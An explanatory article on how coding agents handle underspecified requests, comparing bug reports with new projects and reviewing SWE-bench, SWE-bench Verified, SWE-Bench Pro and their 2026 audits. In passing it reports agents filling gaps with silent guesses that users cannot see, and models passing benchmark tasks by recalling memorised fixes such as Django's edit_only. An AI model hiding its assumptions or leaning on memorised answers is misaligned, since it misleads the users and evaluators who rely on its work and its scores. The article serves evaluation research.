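# Underspecified requirements for coding agents: new projects compared with bug reports

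## What a bug report settles and what a new project leaves open

Coding agents are language models that read and edit files and run commands to complete a programming task. People give them two broad kinds of work. In repair work, a user of existing software reports a fault by opening an issue, which is an entry in the project's tracker (a bug report or feature request), and the agent edits the code until the fault is gone. In a greenfield project, someone describes software they want, and the agent builds it from scratch.

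Bug reports and requests for new projects both leave things out. A request is *underspecified* if it lacks information that even an expert would need to be sure of producing an acceptable solution. A programmer can ask the client for the missing information, and an agent often can too. But an agent can also fill each gap with an assumption and deliver a finished program that doesn't show where the assumptions are. A *silent guess* is an assumption that the agent makes about a missing requirement without asking or telling the user. The harm from silent guesses depends a good deal on how many of them a request calls for, and bug reports and new projects differ sharply in that number.

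### Two requests side by side

A user of sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, reported a failure in `kernS`, a function that turns a string into a mathematical expression. The report is a few lines long and contains the input string `(2*x)/(x-1)`, the call that passes it to `kernS`, and the resulting error message about a variable, `kern`, that the code used before giving it a value. The reporter did not write what `kernS` should have returned.

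OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses the issue as an example of a good one. Software developers OpenAI had recruited to review such issues gave it the best mark on their scale and noted that the example input made the error easy to reproduce. The test that decides whether a fix is correct calls `kernS` on the same string and checks that the result equals `2*x/(x-1)`. The issue's text didn't include this expected value, but no competent programmer would have needed to ask for it, since a function that reads expressions should return the expression written in the string.

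A one-line request for a new project might be "Build us a booking site that handles refunds." The agent can infer that customers will reserve something and sometimes get money back. The table shows how much each request leaves undecided.

| | The `kernS` issue | The booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One function in an existing library. Open: whether other inputs fail for the same reason | What customers book, whether they need accounts, whether the site takes payment itself, what staff can see and change |
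| Behaviour | The right value follows from the purpose of the function | Which cancellations earn a refund, how much of the price, how soon, and who approves it |
| Exceptions | How to treat malformed text; the existing code already has an answer | No-shows, cancellations by the business, expired cards, two refund requests for one booking |
| Interfaces | Name, argument and return type already exist | Payment provider, calendar, email, web page or phone app, format of the records |
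| What counts as done | The call returns the right value and nothing else breaks | Open |

The `kernS` column also has gaps, but an agent can fill most of them by reading sympy's code or running it. The booking site has no code to read, so only the client can supply the missing details, and the client may not have thought about them yet. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks built from real freelance jobs, uses a fictional commission with the same gap, in which the client wants refunds but has not told the freelancer which cancellations qualify. The request as written would fit both a program that refunds every cancellation and one that refunds only those the business has approved.

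The row on interfaces matters because an automated check can run only if the builder and the tester have agreed on how to start the program, feed it input and read its output. For `kernS`, that agreement already exists. Two good booking sites could each fail the tests written for the other simply because one accepts dates in a format that the other rejects.

### How an issue becomes a task with a right answer

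It is much easier to study agents on issues than on new projects because open-source software supplies both the problem and a way to check the solution. The best-known collection of such problems is *SWE-bench*. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code and issues. They kept the pull requests that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files, because they reasoned that a contributor who changes the tests has probably added one for that issue.

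They then ran the tests from each pull request twice, once on the old code and once with the rest of the change in place. A candidate survived only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also threw out candidates that would not install or run. These filters left 2,294 tasks, each with four parts:

- the text of the issue, 195 words long on average;
- the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, on average about 438,000 lines;
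- hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, comprising those that must change from fail to pass and those that passed before and must keep passing;
- the gold patch, the code change that the human developers actually made, which serves as the reference solution.

The agent receives the issue and the codebase and submits an edit. According to OpenAI, the edit must pass both the fail-to-pass tests, which show whether it solves the problem, and a second set, which shows whether it has broken something unrelated. The second set is usually larger. Jimenez and colleagues count a median of 51 tests per task that check existing behaviour, while the gold patch changes about 33 lines on average. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks in which its edit passes all the hidden tests.

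Much of the specification of a SWE-bench task is therefore outside the issue. Those 51 tests are, in effect, a list of requirements that earlier developers wrote in checkable form. The agent cannot see which of them will run, but it can see the code whose behaviour they describe. A client who commissions a new booking site has no such list. Somebody must find out what the client requires and then write acceptance tests, which check that the software meets those requirements whatever its internal design.

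SWE-bench's filters also slightly exaggerate the contrast between bug reports and new projects. They exclude requests that were never resolved or were resolved without a test, which leaves the more checkable part of what people write in issue trackers. Even for these requests, the tests come from the developers' solution rather than the reporter's text, so the two don't match perfectly. Reviewers for OpenAI flagged 38.3% of the issues they sampled as underspecified.

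### Missing, ambiguous, or left to the builder

People call a request vague for three different reasons, and only two of them make it underspecified in the sense used here.

Information may be missing. The booking client has a rule about refunds, or will certainly want one, but has not stated it, so the agent cannot find it by rereading the request.

The wording of a requirement may have several readings. Suppose the client adds, "Customers can get a refund within 48 hours." That could mean within 48 hours of making the booking, or up to 48 hours before the booked time, or that the money must arrive within 48 hours of the request. The client has a definite rule in mind and believes the sentence expresses it. An ambiguous requirement is in some ways worse than a missing one, because the agent may settle on one reading without noticing that it has guessed.

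The requester may also have no preference. The client hasn't said which database the site should use and wouldn't have an opinion if asked. Any sensible choice is acceptable, so the request lacks nothing an expert would need. Good specifications leave this kind of freedom on purpose. Li and colleagues specify how their tests will invoke each program, including its inputs and outputs, and leave the internal design entirely to the agent.

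When a request leaves out a detail, the agent often can't tell whether the client doesn't care about it or forgot to mention it. The booking request mentions neither the database nor the refund deadline, and only knowledge of how such businesses work suggests that the deadline matters and the database does not. Asking about the database would waste the client's time. Whether the agent should ask about the deadline depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do and whether the answer is available elsewhere. Context can also turn an unimportant detail into a requirement. The choice of database becomes a requirement if the client's accountant already has software that reads only one kind, and a function's name, which no user ever sees, becomes one if a hidden test calls the function by that name.

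### How guesses compound

Suppose that a request leaves *n* decisions open, that the agent guesses all of them, and that each guess matches what the client wanted with probability *p*. If the guesses are independent and a single wrong one makes the result unacceptable, the probability of an acceptable result is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.9:

| Open decisions | Chance that every guess is right |
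|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

Seven guesses bring the chance of getting them all right below one half. With twenty decisions open, the agent would have to be right about each one roughly 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of getting them all right. This is why a level of guesswork that does little harm in bug fixing can ruin a new project. The `kernS` fix involves perhaps one real judgement, whether other inputs need attention too. The table above lists well over a dozen for the booking site, and it is far from complete.

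The calculation makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that guesses about one client are independent, which is unlikely. An agent will probably get the deposit, the cancellation deadline and the check-in times all right if it has worked out that the client runs a small guesthouse, and all wrong if it has pictured a concert hall. This clustering makes the chance of getting every decision right higher than the table suggests. In the extreme case, where a single judgement determines all twenty answers, the chance stays at 90%. The second assumption is that every decision matters. Real clients accept some wrong guesses and can easily correct others if they see the software early, so *n* should count only the decisions over which the client would refuse the work. Automated marking is stricter. SWE-bench requires every test to pass, and Li and colleagues give a task 1 if all acceptance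 tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The 0.9 figure is not measured either. Some guesses are nearly certain, such as that the site should not sell the same room twice for one night, while others are close to coin flips, such as whether a late cancellation gets a half refund or none. The calculation shows the direction and rough size of the effect, but the 12% is not a forecast for any actual project.

### Bug reports with gaps of their own

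The `kernS` issue is more complete than most bug reports. In *Detecting Missing Information in Bug Descriptions*, Chaparro, Lu and colleagues (2017) read 2,912 reports from nine software systems, including Firefox, Eclipse and Docker, and checked each for the three things developers want from a report. They found that 93.5% described the observed behaviour, 51.4% gave steps to reproduce it and 35.2% described the expected behaviour. Only 22.1% included all three. Firefox reports gave steps to reproduce (76.4%) and expected behaviour (67.4%) much more often, which the researchers attributed to a template that asks for each item by name.

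Those figures overstate how much a programmer would be missing. The coders counted only explicit statements in ordinary language in the body of the report, ignoring code snippets, logs and titles. They also did not count expected behaviour that a reader could infer, although Chaparro and colleagues note that it is usually the opposite of what the reporter observed. The body of the `kernS` issue is code and an error message, so it would probably have scored zero on all three counts, yet OpenAI's reviewers found it entirely clear.

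An older survey is consistent with the view that expected behaviour is the detail developers can most easily do without in a bug report. *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (Bettenburg, Just and colleagues, 2008) draws on 466 responses from experienced developers and reporters on the Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla projects. Of the developers who had used steps to reproduce, 83% placed them among the three most helpful items. The corresponding figures were 57% for stack traces (listings of the function calls in progress when a program failed), 51% for test cases and only 22% for expected behaviour. Incomplete information was by far the most common problem developers encountered.

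Reporters left gaps in bug reports even though they largely knew what developers needed. Their ranking of what developers need agreed closely with the developers' own (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), but what they supplied bore no relation to what developers found most important (a correlation of −0.04). The useful items were hard to produce. Three quarters of the reporters who had ever supplied a test case counted it among the three most difficult things to provide. Some reports contained no usable information at all. Bettenburg and colleagues found one in the Eclipse tracker whose entire description was "wqqwqw".

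Bug reports are often incomplete, but they differ from requests for new projects in what they leave out. A bug report typically omits a fact about an existing program, such as the version, the input or the sequence of clicks. With enough effort, a developer or an agent that can run the code may recover that fact without the reporter. A request for a new project typically omits a decision, and experiments can't reveal what the client would have decided. Bug reports sometimes need decisions too, such as whether odd behaviour is a fault or deliberate, but usually only one or two.

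Feature requests fall between bug reports and new projects. SWE-bench includes them alongside bug reports, but Chaparro and colleagues left them out of their sample. If the booking site already exists and a customer writes, "Please let us cancel online," the accounts, the payment provider and the look of the pages are all in the codebase, and an agent should follow them. The request still leaves open whether an online cancellation earns a refund, as the one-line commission did, and what to name any new function that a hidden test might call.

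### Why clients cannot state everything at the start

Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system is for, has long held that telling clients to write better requests can help only so far. *Requirements Engineering* (Nuseibeh and Easterbrook, 2000) surveys the reasons. A system has many stakeholders, including the people who pay for it, use it and build it, and their goals differ and may conflict. At the booking business, the owner may want to keep deposits while the receptionist wants fewer arguments at the desk, so a single statement from "the client" would hide an unsettled dispute.

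Experts also have tacit knowledge that they cannot inspect, so their answers to an analyst's questions may not match what they do. The receptionist might say in good faith that refunds stop a day before arrival, but waive the rule for every regular guest. Requirements also change during development and after delivery, partly because a new system changes the work it was meant to support. For these reasons, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook prefer the term "elicitation" to "capture", which suggests that finished requirements already exist and that the right questions would collect them. They also cite evidence that requirements that developers misunderstand or omit become more expensive to fix as the project goes on.

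In *No Silver Bullet*, an essay on why software stays hard to build, Brooks (1987) considered deciding precisely what to build the hardest single part of the work. He thought that clients usually do not know which questions need answers. Even an instruction to make the new system work like the old paper one is too simple, he argued, because nobody ever wants exactly that. He concluded that a client cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, even with an engineer's help. He recommended building a prototype, a rough version that performs the main functions and ignores the exceptional cases, so that the client has something to react to. On this view, it is a mistake to buy software the usual way, by specifying it, inviting bids, having it built and then installing it.

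Brooks argued from long experience and offered no measurements. The conversations behind *SWE-Clar* provide some that bear indirectly on his claim. Li and colleagues, several of whom work for the freelance marketplace Upwork, drew their 100 tasks from jobs there that had each paid at least US$4,000. They observe that such jobs typically begin with important functions and interfaces unspecified. For each requirement missing from the opening request, they identified when the client and freelancer first made it explicit. On average, 69.2% of these requirements had come up within the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time from first message to last.

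This does not fit well with the strongest reading of Brooks, since many requirements seem to have come out in conversation when there was probably little software to try. His weaker claim still holds, because nearly a third came later. The sample is also skewed. The researchers chose jobs with at least 20 messages and eight milestones whose results they could check by automated tests, and they excluded design work that is hard to judge objectively, where clients seem most likely to know what they want only when they see it. They also caution that message times do not show when the freelancer began to write code. The figure gives someone commissioning software from an agent reason to expect that early questions will bring out many requirements, but that some will still be missing when the questions stop.

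## Removing underspecified issues from a benchmark

If an issue leaves out something that its hidden tests check, an agent can fix the bug correctly and still fail. The simplest remedy is to remove the task. In August 2024, OpenAI removed such tasks from SWE-bench with the help of the benchmark's creators, and published 500 of the surviving tasks as *SWE-bench Verified*. AI companies adopted it as a standard measure and reported their scores when they released new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores, partly because many of the 500 tasks turned out to be underspecified too.

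### The screening

OpenAI randomly selected 1,699 SWE-bench issues and recruited 93 developers with Python experience to judge them. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 issues that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then judged each issue separately. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur et al., 2025), a study of how to automate such labelling, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours.

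The developers followed a rubric, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions*. They read the text of the issue but not the discussion below it or any linked pages, since the agent would see neither. They scored the text by imagining an experienced engineer who could see the whole codebase but could not ask for clarification. Then they read the gold patch and the tests and judged whether all reasonable solutions would pass.

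| Level | Text of the issue | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "it is clear what is required for a successful solution" | "The tests perfectly cover all possible solutions" |
| 1 | "some blanks to fill in", but "a sensible interpretation of what is required" | "some unusual solutions may be missed" |
| 2 | "vague and there is room for ambiguity" | "some perfectly reasonable solutions may be missed by the tests" |
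| 3 | "almost impossible to understand what you are being asked to do without further information" | "too narrow/broad", or "look for something different than what the issue is about" |

OpenAI removed a task if any of the three labels for either its text or its tests was 2 or above. It also removed tasks for which any annotator reported another major problem. Level 1 was acceptable because the engineer has gaps to fill, but there is one sensible way to fill them.

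The developers flagged even more issues for tests that might reject a valid solution (61.1%) than for underspecified text (38.3%), and OpenAI removed 68.3% of the issues in all. The two flagged shares add up to 99.4% but together cover at most the 68.3% that OpenAI removed, so at least 31.1% of the issues had both flags. That is at least four in five of the issues with underspecified text.

### Two labels for one gap

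One of the removed tasks, from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, shows why the flags overlap so much. A user noticed that `TfidfVectorizer`, which turns text into numbers, accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it. In the report (scikit-learn-14520), the user links to two lines of code and ends by asking whether they have missed something.

A programmer could reasonably make the setting work, delete it, or keep it and warn people that it does nothing. The maintainers chose to warn, and the hidden test checks the warning's exact wording, including the version in which support for the setting would end. The maintainers agreed on that wording in a discussion the agent cannot see.

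The rubric uses this issue as its example of both level 2 for text and level 3 for tests. Both labels describe the same gap, since the test requires a decision by the maintainers that the text omits. Adding that decision and the wording of the warning to the issue would make the test fair. Loosening the test is harder, because a version that accepted any wording would still reject a fix that made `copy` work, and a version that accepted all three repairs would check very little.

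In other tasks, only the tests are at fault. By OpenAI's percentages, between 23% and 30% of the issues were flagged for their tests but not for their text. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) identifies 112 removed tasks in which all three annotators found the issue clear, thought the tests would probably reject valid solutions, and reported no other major problem. A better bug report would not have been the obvious remedy for these tasks, because the reporter had described the fault clearly and the tests checked a detail of one particular fix.

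### What it costs to act on every objection

Suppose that each of the three annotators wrongly flags 10% of sound tasks and misses the problem in 30% of faulty ones, and that they make their mistakes independently. OpenAI's rule keeps a task only if all three pass it, so it would keep 72.9% of sound tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and discard 27.1%. A majority vote would discard only 2.8% of sound tasks, but it would keep 21.6% of faulty ones, compared with 2.7% under OpenAI's rule.

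| Rule | Sound tasks lost | Faulty tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator decides | 10% | 30% |
| Remove if at least two of three object | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| Remove if any of three objects (OpenAI's rule) | 27.1% | 2.7% |

The error rates are invented, but the trade-off is real, and OpenAI accepted it knowingly, describing its filter as probably overzealous. It had 1,699 issues to choose from and a target of 500, so it could discard some sound tasks, whereas every faulty task it kept would distort the scores. Assuming that annotators err independently probably overstates the loss. If the same unfamiliar convention in a codebase confuses all three annotators, they wrongly flag the same tasks, and the loss falls back towards 10%.

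The published labels show that the annotators often disagreed. Oliva and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the tests and 0.24 for the text (0.21 in another part of their paper), below the usual minimum of about 0.67. They also tried the procedure themselves, with seven researchers spending 882 hours labelling 840 issues from a different collection. The researchers met every week to settle conflicts, but their agreement never reached the minimum.

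With agreement this low, OpenAI's rule must have removed many tasks that only one annotator had flagged. The agreement statistic doesn't show whether that annotator had misread the issue or was the only one to spot a real problem. OpenAI chose the rule because annotators easily miss problems, and its later audit suggests that three annotators still missed many, even though any one of them could have a task removed.

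### Higher scores and shorter tasks

GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of Verified, in both cases with the best open-source *scaffold* then available (the program around a model that gives it tools and steers its work). Easier tasks would also have raised the score, so OpenAI compared results within bands of difficulty, using the annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer. Within each band, the rates in SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset chosen to be easier, were about the same as in the original, while those in Verified were higher, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contain most of the tasks. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had removed unfair tasks at every level of difficulty.

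Some of the removed tasks were still solvable, though. If GPT-4o's 33.2% is typical of the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, those tasks account for about 10.5 points of its original 16%. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, so it resolved roughly 8% of them. Some of the tasks it resolved were presumably sound, and in others the agent may have guessed what the tests required.

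The filter also reduced the share of long tasks. The annotators estimated that 22.2% of the original issues would take more than an hour, compared with 9% of those in Verified (45 of 500), even though OpenAI included as many long tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed the screening, about 12% of long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of short ones.

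A long task usually involves more decisions and more tests, and one unstated decision is enough for an annotator to object. Longer tasks should therefore draw more objections, so the filter removed the issues that most resemble new projects at the highest rate.

Brand and Denain (2025) describe the remaining tasks in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI. They cite an analysis by Amazon that classified 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The human fix changed five lines on average in the 39% of tasks that annotators thought would take under 15 minutes, and 14 lines in the 52% rated between 15 minutes and an hour. Brand and Denain attribute some of this to SWE-bench's original design, since accepted changes that also touch the tests tend to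 be small, isolated repairs. The annotators then removed issues that someone with more context might have been able to solve.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best scores on Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that o3, a model from the previous year, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they raised.

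They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one solution and rejecting others that worked. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour the issue never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, comes with a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user asked for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code. The developers who added this feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the issue doesn't mention. An agent that gives its helper another name, or doesn't write one, gets an import error before any test checks its diagrams.

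In sympy-18199, the tests check for fixes that the issue doesn't mention. The issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that looks for numbers that leave a given remainder when raised to a power and divided by another number. It describes, with an example, how the function misses the answer 0 in certain cases. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also dealt with two other issues. The tests cover all three, but the benchmark includes the text of only one. OpenAI found that models often made the described repair correctly and then failed on the other two. An agent would have been unlikely to avoid this by asking questions, because nothing in the text suggests that anything is missing.

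In a third task, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 supplied it. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, a framework for building websites, had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, so it had learned the missing requirement from the real project's later history. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

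The discovery led OpenAI to test for memorisation more widely. It used one model to probe three others (a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about Verified tasks. Each could reproduce parts of the original fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. When the issue text omits what the test requires, a model that has memorised the project has an advantage over one that reasons equally well about the request. That advantage disappears in a request for new software, because there is no earlier solution to memorise.

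### How many faulty tasks remain

The percentages in OpenAI's audit correspond to 82 faulty tasks. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, gives the number of tasks with narrow tests as 49 and with wide tests as 26, which leaves seven others. If the auditors judged correctly, at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, even if all 362 tasks outside the audit are sound.

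OpenAI's figure is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. They had started with 85 tasks that none of the top five agents on the public leaderboard could solve, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gave about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved gave 10%. Applying the same rate to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives 48 tasks, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is still within their range, so the choice of tasks explains little of the difference. OpenAI's reviewers found fault with hard tasks more often, perhaps because at least six people looked at each. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, is now labelled "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate.

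Two later reviews covered all 500 tasks. In one of them, *PAIChecker*, Wang, Xu and He (2026) compared each issue by hand with the pull request its tests came from and found a mismatch in 68 cases, or 13.6%. They counted an issue as incomplete only if a project maintainer had asked for more information or the discussion had changed what the issue requested, which is a stricter standard than OpenAI's. Eighteen tasks met it. In 22 tasks the pull request did more than the issue asked, and in 30 the developers' own fix was defective or unfinished (a task could fall into more than one group). Of the 34 tasks that none of 131 agents had solved, 41.2% had a mismatch, compared with 5.7% of those that more than 100 agents had solved.

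Aggarwal and Hu gave two language models the issue and tests for each task and asked each model whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had seen neither the tests nor the original solution would pass. Both answers were no for 117 tasks in Verified, or 23%. On tasks whose status was already known, the two models together had caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The flagged share of Verified again rose with task length, from 13% of tasks rated under 15 minutes to 58% of those rated over an hour.

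| Review | Tasks examined | Counted as faulty | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 unsolved tasks, then extrapolated | Unclear issue or overly strict tests | 5–10% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 500 | Issue and pull request do not match | 13.6% |
| OpenAI (2026) | 138 hard tasks | Serious fault in the tests or description | At least 16.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | Tests reject some reasonable fix | 23% |

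The 23% is the least certain of these figures, because the judges could not see the codebase and may have treated a detail as unspecified when the existing code specified it. Aggarwal and Hu therefore also had a language model loosen the suspect tests. Of 2,186 fixes by leading agents that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the loosened ones.

That figure overstates the number of good fixes, since a looser test also accepts some bad ones. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the fixes that had failed then passed. Some cases are hard to dispute, though. In pylint-4661, the issue is a request for pylint to follow a convention for where programs store their data, and it names the folder `~/.local/share`. The original test requires a different folder, one for temporary files. All 30 leading agents failed that test and passed the looser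 version.

Agents can sometimes pass faulty tasks. If they could never pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI faulted, no score could exceed 83.6%, yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% later in 2026, so it must have passed about 50 of them. Anthropic argues that memorisation does not explain the model's improvement. An agent could also pass by following a convention in the codebase or by guessing what the developers chose. In all these cases, the result depends partly on something other than how well the agent carried out the request.

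### Whether removal is the right remedy

The argument for removing such tasks is that an agent should fail only because of its own mistakes. An agent that fixes the bug but chooses a sensible function name other than the one the hidden test expects gets the same zero as an agent that misunderstood the bug. This hardly affected comparisons while agents failed most tasks for ordinary reasons, but once scores passed 80%, the faulty tasks accounted for much of the remaining difference between the best models. Glaese told Latent Space that Verified had begun to measure how well agents guess function names.

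Brand and Denain raise the main objection, which is that filtering keeps issues with a clear description and an unambiguous solution, while real requests are often vague and rely on the engineer's experience to fill in the missing details. An agent could do very well on the filtered set without being able to fill in those details. Watkins partly agrees. She told Latent Space that she would like evaluations with somewhat underspecified problems, to see whether a model makes reasonable design decisions.

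The objection is right about what a score on Verified leaves out, but that doesn't mean OpenAI should have kept the faulty tasks. A good engineer faced with the scikit-learn report would ask the maintainers what they wanted to do with `copy`. SWE-bench gives the agent nobody to ask, and the test accepts only the maintainers' own wording. An agent would get no credit for noticing the ambiguity or for making a different but sensible decision. To measure those skills, an evaluation needs someone who can answer questions or a marker who can accept several solutions. Ambig-SWE, for example, takes Verified tasks and makes their descriptions vague on purpose, so that the missing information is known.

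Removing underspecified issues therefore does little harm as long as people interpret the scores correctly. A high score on Verified is evidence that an agent can make small repairs when the request is clear. It gives almost no information about whether the agent would notice that a request for a booking site omits cancellations.

Even carefully prepared benchmarks can contain underspecified tasks. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the task descriptions from scratch and reviewed them, and found 29 of its 113 descriptions (25.7%) underspecified. It generated extra tests from the reference solution and looked for requirements that the description didn't state and that most otherwise successful agents had missed. Writers who already know the solution may find it hard to notice what they have left out.

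Anyone who screens tasks should therefore check them again after capable agents have tried them. Watkins said that faults are much easier to find when looking at a strong agent's attempt than without one, which may be why OpenAI's engineers found so many in 2026 that the annotators had missed in 2024. A first pass need not be expensive. Aggarwal and Hu paid about $94 for all the judging in their main study, which covered Verified, the tasks they used to check the judges, and another benchmark of 731 tasks.

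Removing an issue wastes a usable task when the fault is easy to repair. One sentence telling the agent to provide a function called `get_annotation` would stop the tests for pylint-4551 from rejecting good solutions that use a different name. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of Verified and later audited, adds details of this kind to its tasks.

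## Writing the missing requirements into the task

Instead of removing an underspecified task, benchmark developers can add the requirements that its tests assume. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, did this throughout SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it released in September 2025. This approach keeps long tasks, most of which a filter like OpenAI's would discard. However, the people writing the requirements have to decide how much to tell the agent, and audits in 2026 found that they had often told it too little or too much.

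### From a commit message to a specification

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, and 731 of the tasks are public. Each task comes from two consecutive commits (saved versions of the code), so it doesn't need to start from an issue. The benchmark excludes changes of ten lines or fewer, and its gold patches average 107 lines across four files, about three times as long as those in SWE-bench.

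Commit messages make poor requests. One task began as "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description. A vCard is a file that holds someone's contact details. The writers turned this line into a full bug report with steps to reproduce the failure and a list of expected behaviour. The importer must recognise version 4.0 files, treat the standard fields as it does in older versions, and ignore unknown properties without abandoning the import. The original message didn't mention unknown properties, and a programmer might reasonably have rejected a file containing them or warned the user.

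Each task has a rewritten problem statement of this kind and a list of requirements, which the writers based on the gold patch and the hidden tests. For example, if a test checks for an error message, the requirements include its exact text. If the change adds or alters public functions or classes, the task also has an interface section that lists their names, file locations, inputs and outputs.

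The paper prints one task in full. It comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book published. The request is to use Google Books as a fallback source of book information. The new code should "stage" what it finds, which means holding it ready for import.

| Open decision | Problem statement | Requirements and interface |
|---|---|---|
| When to consult Google Books | When an Amazon lookup fails or only a 13-digit ISBN is available | Only for a 13-digit ISBN that Amazon can't find, and only if the request sets both `high_priority=true` and `stage_import=true` |
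| Several books match | Return no result | Log a warning and stage nothing |
| The record already lists its sources | Not mentioned | Add the new source and keep the old ones |
| Names in the code | Not mentioned | `fetch_google_book`, `process_google_book`, `stage_from_google_books` and others, all in `scripts/affiliate_server.py` |

An agent given only the problem statement could reasonably consult Google Books after every failed lookup, which the requirements forbid. The rule about existing sources also determines how the software behaves, and a wrong guess would lose data. The function names matter only because the tests call them.

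The Open Library task prescribes some of the implementation, although Deng and colleagues say that their requirements describe only behaviour. Its interface includes a general class for lookup workers and a second class that extends it for Amazon. The original developers organised their code this way, so an agent that receives the interface has some of the design work done for it.

### Taking the additions away

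To see how much the additions matter, the researchers ran two models with and without them. Each attempt could take at most 50 turns and cost at most $2.

| Model | Statement, requirements and interface | Statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost about two thirds of their successes, and the gap between them shrank from 3.2 points to 0.2. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to the tests, which accept only a narrow range of solutions. Without the additions, agents have more freedom and submit more varied solutions, particularly when the task is to add a feature. If this explanation is right, many of the extra failures were working solutions that the tests rejected.

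That is probably a large part of the explanation, but the experiment can't show how large. The additions also help an agent write better code by naming the files to change, listing cases it might have forgotten and breaking the work into functions. An agent without them could therefore have failed because it wrote worse code or because it built something different. Running the models with only the interface section would have helped separate the two effects, since names alone would fix most import errors without revealing many decisions about behaviour. Reading a sample of the rejected solutions would have helped too.

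The paper also claims that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The claim may be true if solving a task means writing code a maintainer would accept, but it is not true of passing the tests, at least for these two models.

### Two audits of the repaired tasks

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, an independent auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks from it and urged people not to switch from SWE-bench Verified. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a check of another benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 read each task's instructions, solution and tests and rated how well the tests covered the instructions. The new review used a similar method and also looked for tests that were too strict.

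Many tests were lenient. One task from the forum software NodeBB was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. The auditor suspected that developers had edited those tests only to fit the changed code, and that Scale AI had collected them without checking whether they tested the new behaviour.

The auditor's other main complaint was that the requirements often went well beyond what the tests needed. In a task from the email program Tutanota, the tests covered the main function, but the requirements specified implementation details that no test checked. Such details make the task easier because they reveal part of the solution, but an agent can ignore them without failing any test.

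This was one person's work, with a language model doing much of the analysis, so the individual cases are better evidence than any ranking of the faults. OpenAI's own audit was much larger. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers all 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286:

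- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the codebase, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the problem statement, tests and gold patch before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. Neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so these totals exclude any faults the filter missed. The reviewers sorted the faults into four kinds.

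| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce details of one implementation that the prompt doesn't mention | Working solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Reasonable solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
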